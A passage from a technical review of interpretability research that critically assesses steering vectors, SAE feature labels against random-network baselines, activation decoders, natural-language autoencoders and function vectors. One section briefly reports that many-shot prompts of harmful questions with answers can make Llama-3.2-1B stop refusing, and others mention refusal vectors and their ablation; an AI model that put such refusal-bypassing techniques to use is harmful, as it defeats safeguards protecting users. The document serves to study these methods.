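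|---|---|---|
| Validation prompts | 756 | 91.1% |
| Gambling and investment decisions | 324 | 80.6% |
| Prompts written by another model | 28 | 92.9% |
| Decisions written by another model | 12 | 75.0% |

The model's activations distinguished open from settled outcomes, though less clearly in prompts that asked for a decision. For the steering test, the model read 648 such prompts and chose a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Walsh and Barkett steered it towards "settled" at four strengths and towards "open" at one. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs with steering towards "settled" and by 12 francs with steering towards "open", but if the direction controlled wagers, the two should have had opposite effects. The median change was zero in every case. Within the original pairs, the size of the difference along the direction was also almost uncorrelated with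 the difference in wagers (a correlation of 0.07).

Walsh and Barkett think the direction probably tracks whether an outcome is settled but isn't connected to the process that chooses the numbers. They argue that weak steering wouldn't explain the result, because steering in the opposite direction should still have produced a change of the opposite sign. This argument is not very strong, because if the steering did almost nothing, small average changes of either sign could be noise, and they report no intervals around them.

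The study's own check leaves this possibility open. The researchers asked the model directly whether each outcome was realised or on paper, which tests the direction's meaning about as directly as an output can. Steering towards "realised" raised the share of "realised" answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. This check used a slightly different direction, and some prompts repeated the instructions by mistake. Taken at face value, it suggests that the intervention barely changed what the model treated as settled, which would have given the wagers little reason to change.

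The position of the intervention may matter too. Walsh and Barkett steered only the last token at one layer, so later layers could still attend to the unchanged earlier tokens, which described the win or loss. The variable may also matter only under certain conditions, as x does in the toy network.

A failed steering attempt shows that one change, at one place and over a certain range of strengths, did not control one output. A researcher needs more evidence to conclude that the model doesn't use the information for that output. The researcher should first confirm, by varying the prompts without steering, that the model's wagers depend on whether a loss is settled, since otherwise there is no effect for steering to reproduce. Steering should then reliably change the model's answer to the direct question while leaving its wagers unchanged, and the result should hold at other layers and positions.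 Walsh and Barkett recommend several of these further tests and limit their negative result to the setup they used.

### Labels that fit random networks

Researchers usually have a language model label SAE features from the passages where each one is most active. To score a label, they show a model passages with some words marked. The model predicts from the label alone whether the marked words activate the feature.

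*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to versions of the same models with random weights. For the larger models, the labels of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was wider for small models.

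The random networks had learned nothing, so a good label can't have depended on a learned concept. The labels probably scored well partly because random networks preserve information about their input. If a random network has a fixed starting vector for "bank", the word produces a recognisable activation wherever it appears, and an SAE can find a feature that responds to it. "The word 'bank'" is then an accurate label for that feature. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the label scores fell to near chance.

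Other measures did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract properties, while in random networks they mostly responded to one or a few tokens. *SAEBench* (2025) likewise finds that label scores are only slightly higher for a trained model than for a random one, although the trained model does clearly better on most tests with known answers. The labels may well be correct in both cases, but their scores measure how well someone can predict when a feature is active. A high score therefore doesn't show that a label describes something the network has learned.

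In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a general problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

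In a similar demonstration, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. Several of the main patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Even without training, the model produced different activations for words such as "wonderful" and "dreadful".

One proposed check compares each finding with the results of the same method on randomised copies of the network. In an invented example, a probe scores 84% on a trained model and between 62% and 71% on 99 randomised copies. If training made no difference, the trained model would come first out of 100 only about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But training could account for only the 13 points above the best random copy, rather than the full 34 points above a coin toss.

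Méloux and colleagues call this "a very low bar". A method that fails the comparison hasn't found anything that depends on training, but one that passes may still have found information the network never uses. For example, training could easily produce something like the toy network's copy r, which would beat a random baseline but have no effect on the output.

### Decoders that answer in words

The decoders in *Activation Oracles* were trained on about a million examples to answer questions about activations in plain language. Such decoders aren't limited to short labels or a fixed list of features, but a fluent answer may come from information the decoder learned in training instead of from the activation.

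*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two earlier decoders reveal information from inside a model beyond the text it read. One decoder needed no extra training, while the other had been trained to answer questions about activations. The test questions covered facts such as a country's currency. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trained decoder averaged 64% and the untrained one 38%. The same language model also averaged 64% when given the original text instead of the activations. A benchmark like this therefore can't show that a decoder has found anything in the model beyond that text.

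Li and colleagues next trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented favourite foods, sports and drinks. The decoders, which hadn't seen the biographies, got none of these facts right. They also trained a decoder on the facts and had it read the activations of a model that had never learned them. The decoder still gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question.

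Neither result is quite as damaging as it first appears. Each question in the reversed test had at most ten possible answers, so some of those scores are close to guessing. In a related test with invented people, even a linear probe trained on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time, so the activations may not have made the facts very accessible. Still, without a control of this kind, it is unsafe to rely on a decoder that attributes its own knowledge to another model.

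Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) try to hold the description to the activation itself. In the version that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, training rewards the model that writes the description and the model that rebuilds the activation for making the rebuilt version ĥ close to the original h. The usual score is

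share of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A decoder that always guessed the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be good enough to identify an activation without being true of it. Neighbors might still call a building "the baker's house" years after the baker left, and the name would still identify the building even though it is wrong about who lives there. Since the two halves of a natural language autoencoder learn together, they could develop similar conventions.

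Some evidence supports the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar decoder whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes classified the same activations better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs produced false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

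The researchers also ran tests that count in favour of NLAs. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely reduced the quality of the reconstruction, so the two models were not relying much on a hidden code. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones. In one case, the description of an unfinished couplet suggested that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and steered Claude with the difference. Claude changed its rhyme to fit about half the time. This connects the description to something Claude does, though it doesn't confirm the rest of the text.

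In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. With nearly every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the passage itself. This is better evidence than matching a text-only baseline would be. But the part of the NLA that writes the descriptions is also a trained copy of Qwen3-8B, and could have made some of these inferences itself.

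Bazzani and Mossing's results also suggest that better reconstruction doesn't always mean better descriptions. Scores on all their evaluations improved during the first 100 steps of the main training stage. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. They also got no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may hold little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, no decoder could determine this from the activations, and researchers would have to rerun the model without the hint.

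A decoder's failure to mention a concept also doesn't show that the concept is absent from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. When a decoder does give an answer, it may be too generic to check, as about half of the free-text answers were in a test cited by *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026).

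### Readable neurons

The individual neurons of the MLP layers are a simpler place to look for content. Researchers had largely turned away from them because many seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image classifier, for instance, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. SAEs became popular partly as a way to separate such mixtures.

Newer work is more favourable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, and used them to trace circuits. Sparse features aren't necessarily readable, but if a behaviour depends on only a few neurons, there are fewer to label.

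Neurons have an advantage over probe directions and SAE features because they are parts of the original network, with their own inputs and outputs. A researcher who labels one doesn't have to show that a separately trained tool has found a real component. The label must still do better than labels for neurons in a random network, and changing the neuron must affect the model's behaviour in the way the label predicts. The neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found to carry more than half of the effect on true-or-false verdicts meet the second condition fairly well. A steering vector in the residual stream is harder to label because it can affect many neurons at once, and each neuron may have a clear function even when the combination has no name.

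## Steering studies and control without a unique direction

Even when researchers can't label a vector, they can learn something about it by adding it and measuring what changes. But quite different vectors can produce the same measured effect, so it's hard to say that any one of them *is* the model's concept of politeness or computer code.

### Measuring a steering effect

A steering experiment measures how much adding a vector v changes a behaviour on average, and it should use prompts that were not used to build v. On a multiple-choice question, the experiment might measure the behaviour as the model's score for the desired answer minus its score for the alternative. A positive effect could mean that v promotes the intended behaviour, but adding a random vector of the same size might have had the same effect.

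As a control, researchers steer with random directions of the same length as the steering vector, and these often have effects too. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of one type of story event by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at double that strength. The rate was still 23.7 and 33.9 points higher with the vector meant to increase these events than with the random direction. One random direction is a limited control because another might have behaved differently.

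Using hundreds of random directions helps, but they all test much the same thing because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to v. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and v is typically about 0.016 or −0.016. Random directions therefore can't show how well a vector would do if it pointed partly towards v.

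Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, filled this gap for a vector meant to keep Qwen3-14B truthful when a user is wrong. They compared it with 960 other directions, some random and some made from the same training pairs after randomly swapping which member of a pair counted as truthful. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so they scaled each vector so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount.

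| Cosine with the original vector | Average effect, as a share of the original's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

None of the 320 purely random directions matched the original vector, and reversing the original reversed its effect, so the effect didn't come merely from disturbing the model. But a vector with a cosine of only 0.30 to the original did nearly three quarters as well. Part of this may be because the vectors were matched on how much they disturb unrelated text, so a vector that disturbs it less is applied more strongly. Either way, the experiment supports a claim about a broad range of directions better than a claim about one.

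To learn whether the model relies on the direction when it isn't being steered, researchers also have to ablate it, as they have done with refusal. Random directions are the right comparison for ablation too.

Steering studies should also check for side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) finds that each existing benchmark covers only some of them. AxBench, for example, has 500 steering targets, but outside the target behaviour it checks only whether the model still follows instructions and writes fluently.

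### New prompts with old coincidences

Testing on new prompts is standard practice, but new prompts may share an accidental pattern with the old ones. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in some setting. Answer A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so a vector towards "expected" could also steer towards the letter C.

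To separate the effect of the letters from that of their meanings, they kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. With the original letters, steering raised the target answer relative to its rival by 4.63 on a log-probability scale, after subtracting the effect of random directions. In one reassignment, where A meant normal, B expected and C taboo, steering still favoured the original target letters by 3.07 but worked slightly against the target meanings (−0.97). The letters had a larger effect than the meanings under all five reassignments.

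But on a dataset of moral judgements, the vectors followed meaning more than letters under every reassignment. Gao and colleagues also tested published vectors in free conversation, and found that a refusal vector with a large effect on multiple-choice answers didn't make the model refuse more.

Luo and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their truthfulness vectors. They wrote 64 science questions in two versions, one where the user asserts a wrong answer and one where the user is right. They tested two models and scored each in two ways. Steering helped in all four cases when the user was wrong, but did harm in three of the four when the user was right, as we would expect from a vector that makes the model disagree with people.

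### Which vectors work

An average effect can hide prompts on which steering backfires. If a vector raises the score by 4 on 75 prompts and lowers it by 2 on 25 others, the average is still an increase of 2.5.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat to find the source of this variation. Each vector was the average of 250 differences, one for each pair of contrasting examples. The vector had a larger effect, and shifted behaviour the wrong way on fewer prompts, when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. When their directions varied more, the average described few of the pairs well.

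In Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, the best predictor across six models and 38 datasets was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (total variance of the positive examples + total variance of the negative examples)

Here v is the difference between the two averages. A high ratio means that the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within each. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how steeply the behaviour changed as the steering strength increased, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation in that steepness. The correlation was nearly as strong after controlling for either the layer or the dataset.

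Bhattarai and Alhanai also made artificial activations with a known true direction. In these, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well v recovered that direction. Differences in recovery may also explain the result in real models, but the simulation assumes that a true direction exists. They note that their evidence is correlational and that a third factor could be responsible.

Agreement among the training differences is better evidence of a shared internal direction than one successful steering run, but it doesn't show what the differences have in common. If every positive example ended in C and every negative one in A, the differences might agree closely because of the letters.

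It is also harder to predict which prompts will respond to a given vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) recorded, for each test prompt, the steering strength at which a concept first appeared in the output. Prompts with similar difference vectors didn't need similar strengths (a correlation of −0.034).

### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers couldn't find a unique steering vector from a model's behaviour even with perfect measurements. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the activation. For a small enough intervention,

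change in output ≈ αJv

If a vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n change the output in the same way. All such vectors n form the null space of J.

For example, suppose an activation has three entries and the output has two:

J = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]], v = (1, 2, 0), v′ = (1, 2, 7)

Then Jv = (1, 2) and Jv′ = (1, 2). The third entry doesn't affect the output, so it could be any number. The cosine between v and v′ is only 0.30, and the cosine between (1, 2, 7) and (1, 2, −7) is −0.81, even though they have the same effect.

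Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether something similar happens in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using vectors for formality, sentiment, truthfulness, politeness and agreeableness. They added a random perpendicular component to each vector, steered with both versions and scored the resulting text for the trait. Most differences between the two sets of scores were small, including on new topics and genres, but they reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness on familiar prompts. In the most striking comparison, two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

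They conclude that behavioural evidence alone doesn't justify saying that a vector represents a particular concept. For example, a researcher who has found a vector that makes text more polite shouldn't call it "the politeness direction" for that reason alone.

### What the null space leaves fixed

The conclusion seems right, but the argument leaves more of the vector fixed than the word "non-identifiable" suggests. In the example, every vector with the same first-order effect as v begins with 1 and 2. Only the third entry is free, and setting it to 0 gives the shortest such vector. Someone who knew J could therefore remove the part in its null space and get a unique answer.

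Gao and colleagues did something close to this in real models. They used derivatives to find at most 16 directions to which the relative scores of the answer letters were most sensitive. The part of a steering vector within this small subspace had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of its effect on those scores. The remaining 84.6% of the squared length produced 1.0% of the effect. Finding the influential part does not show that it represents "expected", because it mostly controlled the answer letter.

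The null space also depends on the prompt. Suppose that on a second prompt the output reads the first and third entries of the activation instead:

J₂ = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1]]

Now J₂v = (1, 0) and J₂v′ = (1, 7), so the two vectors change the output differently on the second prompt. In the toy network, the x direction is in the null space only when the gate is 0, while the unused copy r is always in it. Two different vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if their difference lies in the null space for every prompt, and the proof doesn't guarantee that such a difference exists. Counting dimensions doesn't guarantee it either, because a language model has far more output scores than activation entries.

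To support the idea of a large null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations vary over 200 prompts and found appreciable variation in between 57 and 139 directions, out of thousands. But later layers don't necessarily ignore a direction in which activations rarely vary. If the toy network's gate happened to be 0 on all 200 prompts, it would show no variation but would still control the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether the directions with little variation are the same ones that later layers ignore.

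The approximation can fail for large steps too. With x = 3, y = 5 and g = 0, a small change in x doesn't affect the toy network's output, but raising x by 8 changes the output from 5 to 6. Adding a long component from the null space also lengthens the activation, so the rescaling in a transformer may shrink the activation's other components.

The argument also applies only to adding vectors, and two vectors that are interchangeable when added can have different effects when ablated. For example, the activation (1, 2, 0) gives the output (1, 2). Removing its component along v leaves (0, 0, 0), which gives the output (0, 0). Removing its component along v′ subtracts only 5/54 of v′, which gives an output of about (0.91, 1.81). The second ablation changes the output little because v′ points mostly along the third entry, which doesn't affect the output. This is another good reason to run both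 addition and ablation experiments.

### Did the original vectors work?

Two vectors that both fail to make text more polite have the same effect on politeness. Equivalence therefore means little unless v changes the trait score.

Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, and an earlier abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that a vector keeps 95–100% of its efficacy after a perpendicular change. But the paper's main text doesn't give trait scores for the unsteered model next to those for the steered one, so a reader can't tell whether a difference of 0.19 between two vectors is small compared with either vector's effect.

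If two opposing vectors of equal length have exactly the same first-order effect and a cosine of −0.54, the part they share can make up at most 23% of each vector's squared length. That is possible, and Gao and colleagues found an even smaller effective part in their vectors. But two vectors that barely affect the trait could also have matching effects and the same cosine.

The paper reports how far steering moved the model's raw output scores, and these figures don't fit well with equivalence. For formality in Qwen, adding v moved the scores by 43.7, and adding the perpendicular component as well moved them another 40.9. Over the ten combinations of model and trait, the additional movement was between 54% and 105% of the movement from v. The perpendicular components were therefore not close to the null space, even though adding them hardly changed the trait scores.

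Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that replacing v with a random vector moved the output further than adding the perpendicular component did. Adding the component moved the output 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as the replacement. But replacing v means removing one vector and adding another. If the two have equally large effects in unrelated directions, the output moves √2 times as far as it would for one of them, which gives a ratio of 0.71 without any equivalence between steering vectors. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. The ratios for Llama were mostly lower, but v had a larger effect than the perpendicular component in Llama, which explains most of the difference by the same calculation.

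The experiments therefore show that several vectors can get similar trait scores, but not that the model treats them alike. This still undermines calling a vector "the politeness direction" because of its trait score. A safer claim is that the vector contains something that promotes politeness on the prompts tested. Venkatesh and Kurapath list assumptions that would narrow down the possible vectors, such as that the true vector has few non-zero entries or that it must work across several environments.

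### Hundreds of vectors for one behaviour

Ordinary steering methods produce more than one vector for the same behaviour. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, with or without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well. Context can matter more, however. According to *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona the model adopts, and these changes correspond to differences in how the model behaves under steering.

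A deliberate search can find far more vectors with the same effect. One search started with a vector that made the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer a question with Python code when added at layer 8. It then used gradient descent to look for a second vector, perpendicular to the first, that produced similar activations at layer 16, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. More than 800 of the resulting vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python but sometimes in other languages. The cosines between these vectors were zero apart from rounding error. Later vectors mostly led to refusals or ordinary answers.

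Perhaps the new vectors all contain a little of one true "coding" direction. The squares of the cosines between a direction and any set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 perpendicular vectors share the direction equally, each has a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. The new vectors were long, though, at around 20 compared with 7 for the original. A vector of length 20 could therefore have a component of 0.7 along the coding direction, which is what the original would have if its cosine were 0.1. This would also explain why some of the new vectors stopped working when shortened to 7, since their component would fall to 0.25.

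The account doesn't explain what happened when the vectors were averaged. If 20 vectors each have a component of 0.7 along the coding direction, so does their average, which should therefore still produce code, but the average made the model refuse. Scaling the average back up restored the code, so length matters in a way that a simple sum of components doesn't capture. The layers between 8 and 16 are nonlinear and can turn perpendicular inputs into similar outputs, which is what the search rewarded.

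"Coding" can't be identical to each of 800 perpendicular vectors. The model might represent coding redundantly, or most of the vectors might work through routes that the model never uses without steering. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether the model's activations move along any of the vectors when it writes code normally. Until then, the evidence supports only the causal claim that each vector, at a sufficient length, makes this model write code.

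### States that no prompt produces

If steering puts a model into a state that ordinary text could also produce, the model's response is fairly direct evidence about how it handles that text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered state almost surely never exactly matches one that ordinary text could produce.

Prompts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so they produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space. A prompt can reproduce a steered activation only if that activation lands exactly on one of these points. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between the steered activation on one prompt and the natural activation on another. As a function of the model's weights, this distance is smooth enough for a Taylor series to describe it near every point. Such a function is either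 zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability 0, much as a polynomial has only finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere. They construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, so it can be zero only with probability 0. Since there are countably many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair gives a match is also 0.

The proof starts from random initial weights, but earlier work found that ordinary training preserves the relevant property. The proof covers random vectors and the usual difference-of-means vectors. Someone could choose a vector to reproduce another prompt's activation at one token, but the match would almost surely fail at the next.

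The theorem's implications are limited because it concerns exact equality. Moving an activation by a billionth in a random direction would also almost surely take it to a point that no prompt produces, but nobody would expect the model to behave differently. In practice, it matters how far a steered state is from natural ones and whether the difference affects the computation. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness and the theoretical effect of storing activations at limited precision for future work.

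Their experiments provide some evidence about how far steered activations are from natural ones. In three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, they used an algorithm that tries every token at each position until the activation matches. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token every time with steered ones. When they instead accepted the token with the nearest activation, they usually recovered the original prompt, which the model answered as it would have without steering.

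Mishra and colleagues also gave the models up to 64 examples of harmful questions with answers, which can make a model stop refusing. For Llama-3.2-1B, prompts with 32 or 64 examples often did so, but they left its activations further from the steered ones than the question alone did. Mishra and colleagues infer that the two methods work differently inside the model. They may be right, but a prompt with 64 examples changes much more than the tendency to refuse, and all of those changes affect the overall distance. If only a small part of a steering vector produces its effect, as in Gao and colleagues' study, the examples could reproduce that part and still leave the activations far from the steered ones. Measuring how far the examples move the activations along the refusal vector would be a better test.

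Results like these make it risky to say that steering puts a model in the same state as reading about the concept would. The vector may still follow a variable the model uses. In the toy network, for example, the gate selects the task even though no input sets it to 2.

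## Studies that read and steer the same states

An unreadable steering vector is puzzling only if someone has seriously tried to read it. Several studies have steered models and decoded their states in the same experiment, and the most direct evidence comes from function vectors.

### Function vectors

In their first test in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, prompts that paired words with their opposites, and averaged its activations at the last token. When they added this average to the activations at layer 12 while the model processed a prompt with no examples, it gave the opposite of a new word 24.3% of the time.

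To get a stronger vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry the task. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer followed any rule, then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts. The head's effect was

P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, head unchanged)

They averaged this effect over many tasks and chose the ten heads, out of GPT-J's 448, with the largest effects. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. On six tasks, including capitals, French translation and past tenses, adding the vector to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. For the much larger Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The tests used only questions the model could answer when given ten examples, so these figures measure how well the vector triggers an ability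 the model already has.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. For the prompt 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', the opposites vector raised the share of continuations containing the opposite of x from 0.3% to 67.7%.

The logit lens often decoded these vectors into words from the task's range of answers. A capitals vector, for example, might decode to city names, and might work simply by making those names more likely. Todd and colleagues tested whether the decoded tokens were enough to rebuild a working vector and found that they were not. This makes sense, because making every capital more likely doesn't determine which one the model gives for France. A vector that only made certain words more likely should also have worked when added just before the output, but the effect fell sharply in the late layers, so later layers evidently have to process the vector further.

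### Twelve tasks in six models

Nadaf expected to find tasks where the logit lens could decode the answer but no vector could steer the model towards it. The study covered twelve tasks, such as forming plurals, naming an object's colour and spelling a word backwards, each with eight wordings. It used six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

Nadaf added each function vector at different layers and strengths and kept the best result on 50 test prompts. The vectors usually transferred well to new wordings. In base Llama, for example, the opposites vectors averaged 73.8% with their original wording and 74.4% with the seven other wordings.

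To measure readability, Nadaf ran the models on bare prompts without steering and applied the logit lens at each layer. A reading was correct if the first token of the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Both steering and reading counted as successful above 10% accuracy, which gave these totals for the 72 combinations of task and model:

| | Steering succeeded | Steering failed |
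|---|---|---|
| Lens found the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens did not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The most striking of the ten was naming capitals in base Llama. Adding a vector at layer 4 produced the right capital with 0.880 accuracy, but the lens's accuracy was only 0.056 at its best layer.

The vectors were also unreadable. Their top 50 tokens included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday", and on average 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50, depending on the model, were a correct answer to any question in the task. The first-letter task was a partial exception, since about 82% of its tokens in base Llama were single characters, though not the right letters for particular words.

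Nadaf's results look less favourable to the lens than Todd and colleagues' results, perhaps because the two studies built their vectors differently. Todd and colleagues combined the outputs of a few selected heads, while Nadaf subtracted whole states, often at early layers, where the lens works badly.

The pattern also looks more one-sided in the table than it was. Nadaf defines successful steering by the mean accuracy over all eight wordings, but the table's counts match the accuracy for the best wording. The 0.880 for capitals is also the best of eight results, which averaged 0.665 and went as low as 0.22. In base Llama, naming a word's category (such as calling a dog an animal) had a mean accuracy of 0.085, below the threshold, yet it is counted among the ten steerable cases. Under the stated definition, reading and steering both succeeded in 53 combinations, only reading succeeded in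 8, only steering in 9, and neither in 2.

There were mismatches in both directions. Three of the eight readable-only cases came from a task that reversed the sentiment of a phrase. In that task the reading only had to distinguish positive from negative, and a 10% threshold is far too low for a two-way choice. Excluding the task leaves five readable-only cases and nine steerable-only cases.

Nadaf also states that steering did at least as well as the lens for every task and model, but the detailed results contain exceptions. For English-to-Spanish translation in base Mistral, the lens reached 1.000, while the best steering result was 0.92.

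### Reading an answer before the task has started

For capitals in base Llama, the lens did best at layer 32, the last layer, where its output is the model's own next-token prediction. It scored only 0.056 there because the unsteered model rarely ranked the right capital among its ten most likely next tokens. The unsteered model also answered only 8% of these prompts correctly.

The same was true of most of the ten cases. In seven of them, the unsteered model was right less than 10% of the time. If a vector starts a task that the model wasn't doing, there is no reason to expect the answer to be present before steering.

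Nadaf also read the state after steering, which is a fairer test. In instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the vector raised the lens's accuracy on object colours from 1.2% to 91.8%. In base Llama, its accuracy on capitals did not exceed 7.8% at any later layer. Nadaf suggests that function vectors in Mistral cause the answer to be written in a form the lens can decode, while those in Llama and Gemma change attention or MLP processing without making the answer decodable.

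The apparent difference between the model families may simply reflect how the two tests were scored. Steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but the lens was checked at only one position. At the last layer, the lens reads what the model is about to output, so it will detect the answer if that is the next token. A steered Llama that writes "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test but could fail the lens test. Applying the lens at each generated position would show whether the model families really differ.

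The scoring may also have inflated the first-letter results, which account for three of the ten cases. The model generated up to three tokens, and any text that contained the right letter seems to have counted as correct. This could explain why instruction-tuned Gemma scored 41% without examples but only 15% with five, since examples encourage shorter answers with fewer letters.

### Stronger decoders

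Nadaf next tried a version of the tuned lens, which learns to convert each layer's activations into the last layer's format before decoding them. This version learned one scale and one offset for each entry of the activation. Only one of 14 steerable but unreadable cases became readable, and that one barely crossed the threshold, rising from 0.047 to 0.128.

The earlier table had only ten such cases, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The likely reason is that the tuned-lens check scored the sentiment task by the first token of the answer instead of by positive or negative polarity. That would make the task unreadable in four more models where steering had succeeded. This explanation also accounts for the changes in the other totals, and Nadaf names sentiment reversal as one of the extra cases in instruction-tuned Gemma.

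This version of the tuned lens can't combine entries, so it can't undo a rotation of the activation space. This is a serious limitation because individual entries have no special status in the residual stream.

The most powerful decoder was a small neural network with one hidden layer, trained to predict the answer from the unsteered activations. A control network learned from the same activations with shuffled answers, so that the difference between their scores would measure selectivity. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if the real probe reached 0.10 and beat the control by at least 0.05:

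| Task and model | Mean steering accuracy | Logit lens | Trained probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, base Llama | 0.665 | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 |
| Categories, base Llama | 0.085 | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 |
| First letter, tuned Llama | 0.777 | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 |
| First letter, tuned Gemma | 0.748 | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 |
| Capitals, tuned Mistral | 0.265 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 |
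| First letter, base Llama | 0.357 | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 |
| Colours, base Llama | 0.357 | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 |
| Colours, tuned Gemma | 0.575 | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 |
| Colours, tuned Mistral | 0.688 | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 |
| Synonyms, tuned Mistral | 0.367 | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 |

The probe could read the first five cases but not the last five. Nadaf describes the last five as "invisible to every decoder we tried", which is literally true, but the tests had little chance of finding information in most of them.

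Three of the five concern colours. The task has only about eight possible colours, so a list of ten guesses can include all of them. A probe with no information about the object can therefore score close to 90%, and one with perfect information about its colour can't do much better. The control shows that the real probe's high score isn't evidence of colour information, but the comparison can't rule that information out. Counting only the probe's first guess would be more informative.

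The probe's score of 4.9% for synonyms is weak evidence that the information is missing. Nadaf tested the probe on words it hadn't seen in training, and such words usually have answers it hadn't seen either. Because the probe's own output layer had to be trained, it had little chance to learn those answers. The same problem appears on easy tasks. In base Llama, the plain logit lens found 67.8% of past tenses and the trained probe only 5.6%.

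The remaining case is the first letter in base Llama, where the probe beat its control by 2.2 percentage points. This difference is too small to be conclusive, because the test sets contained only about 80 to 150 examples, from far fewer distinct words.

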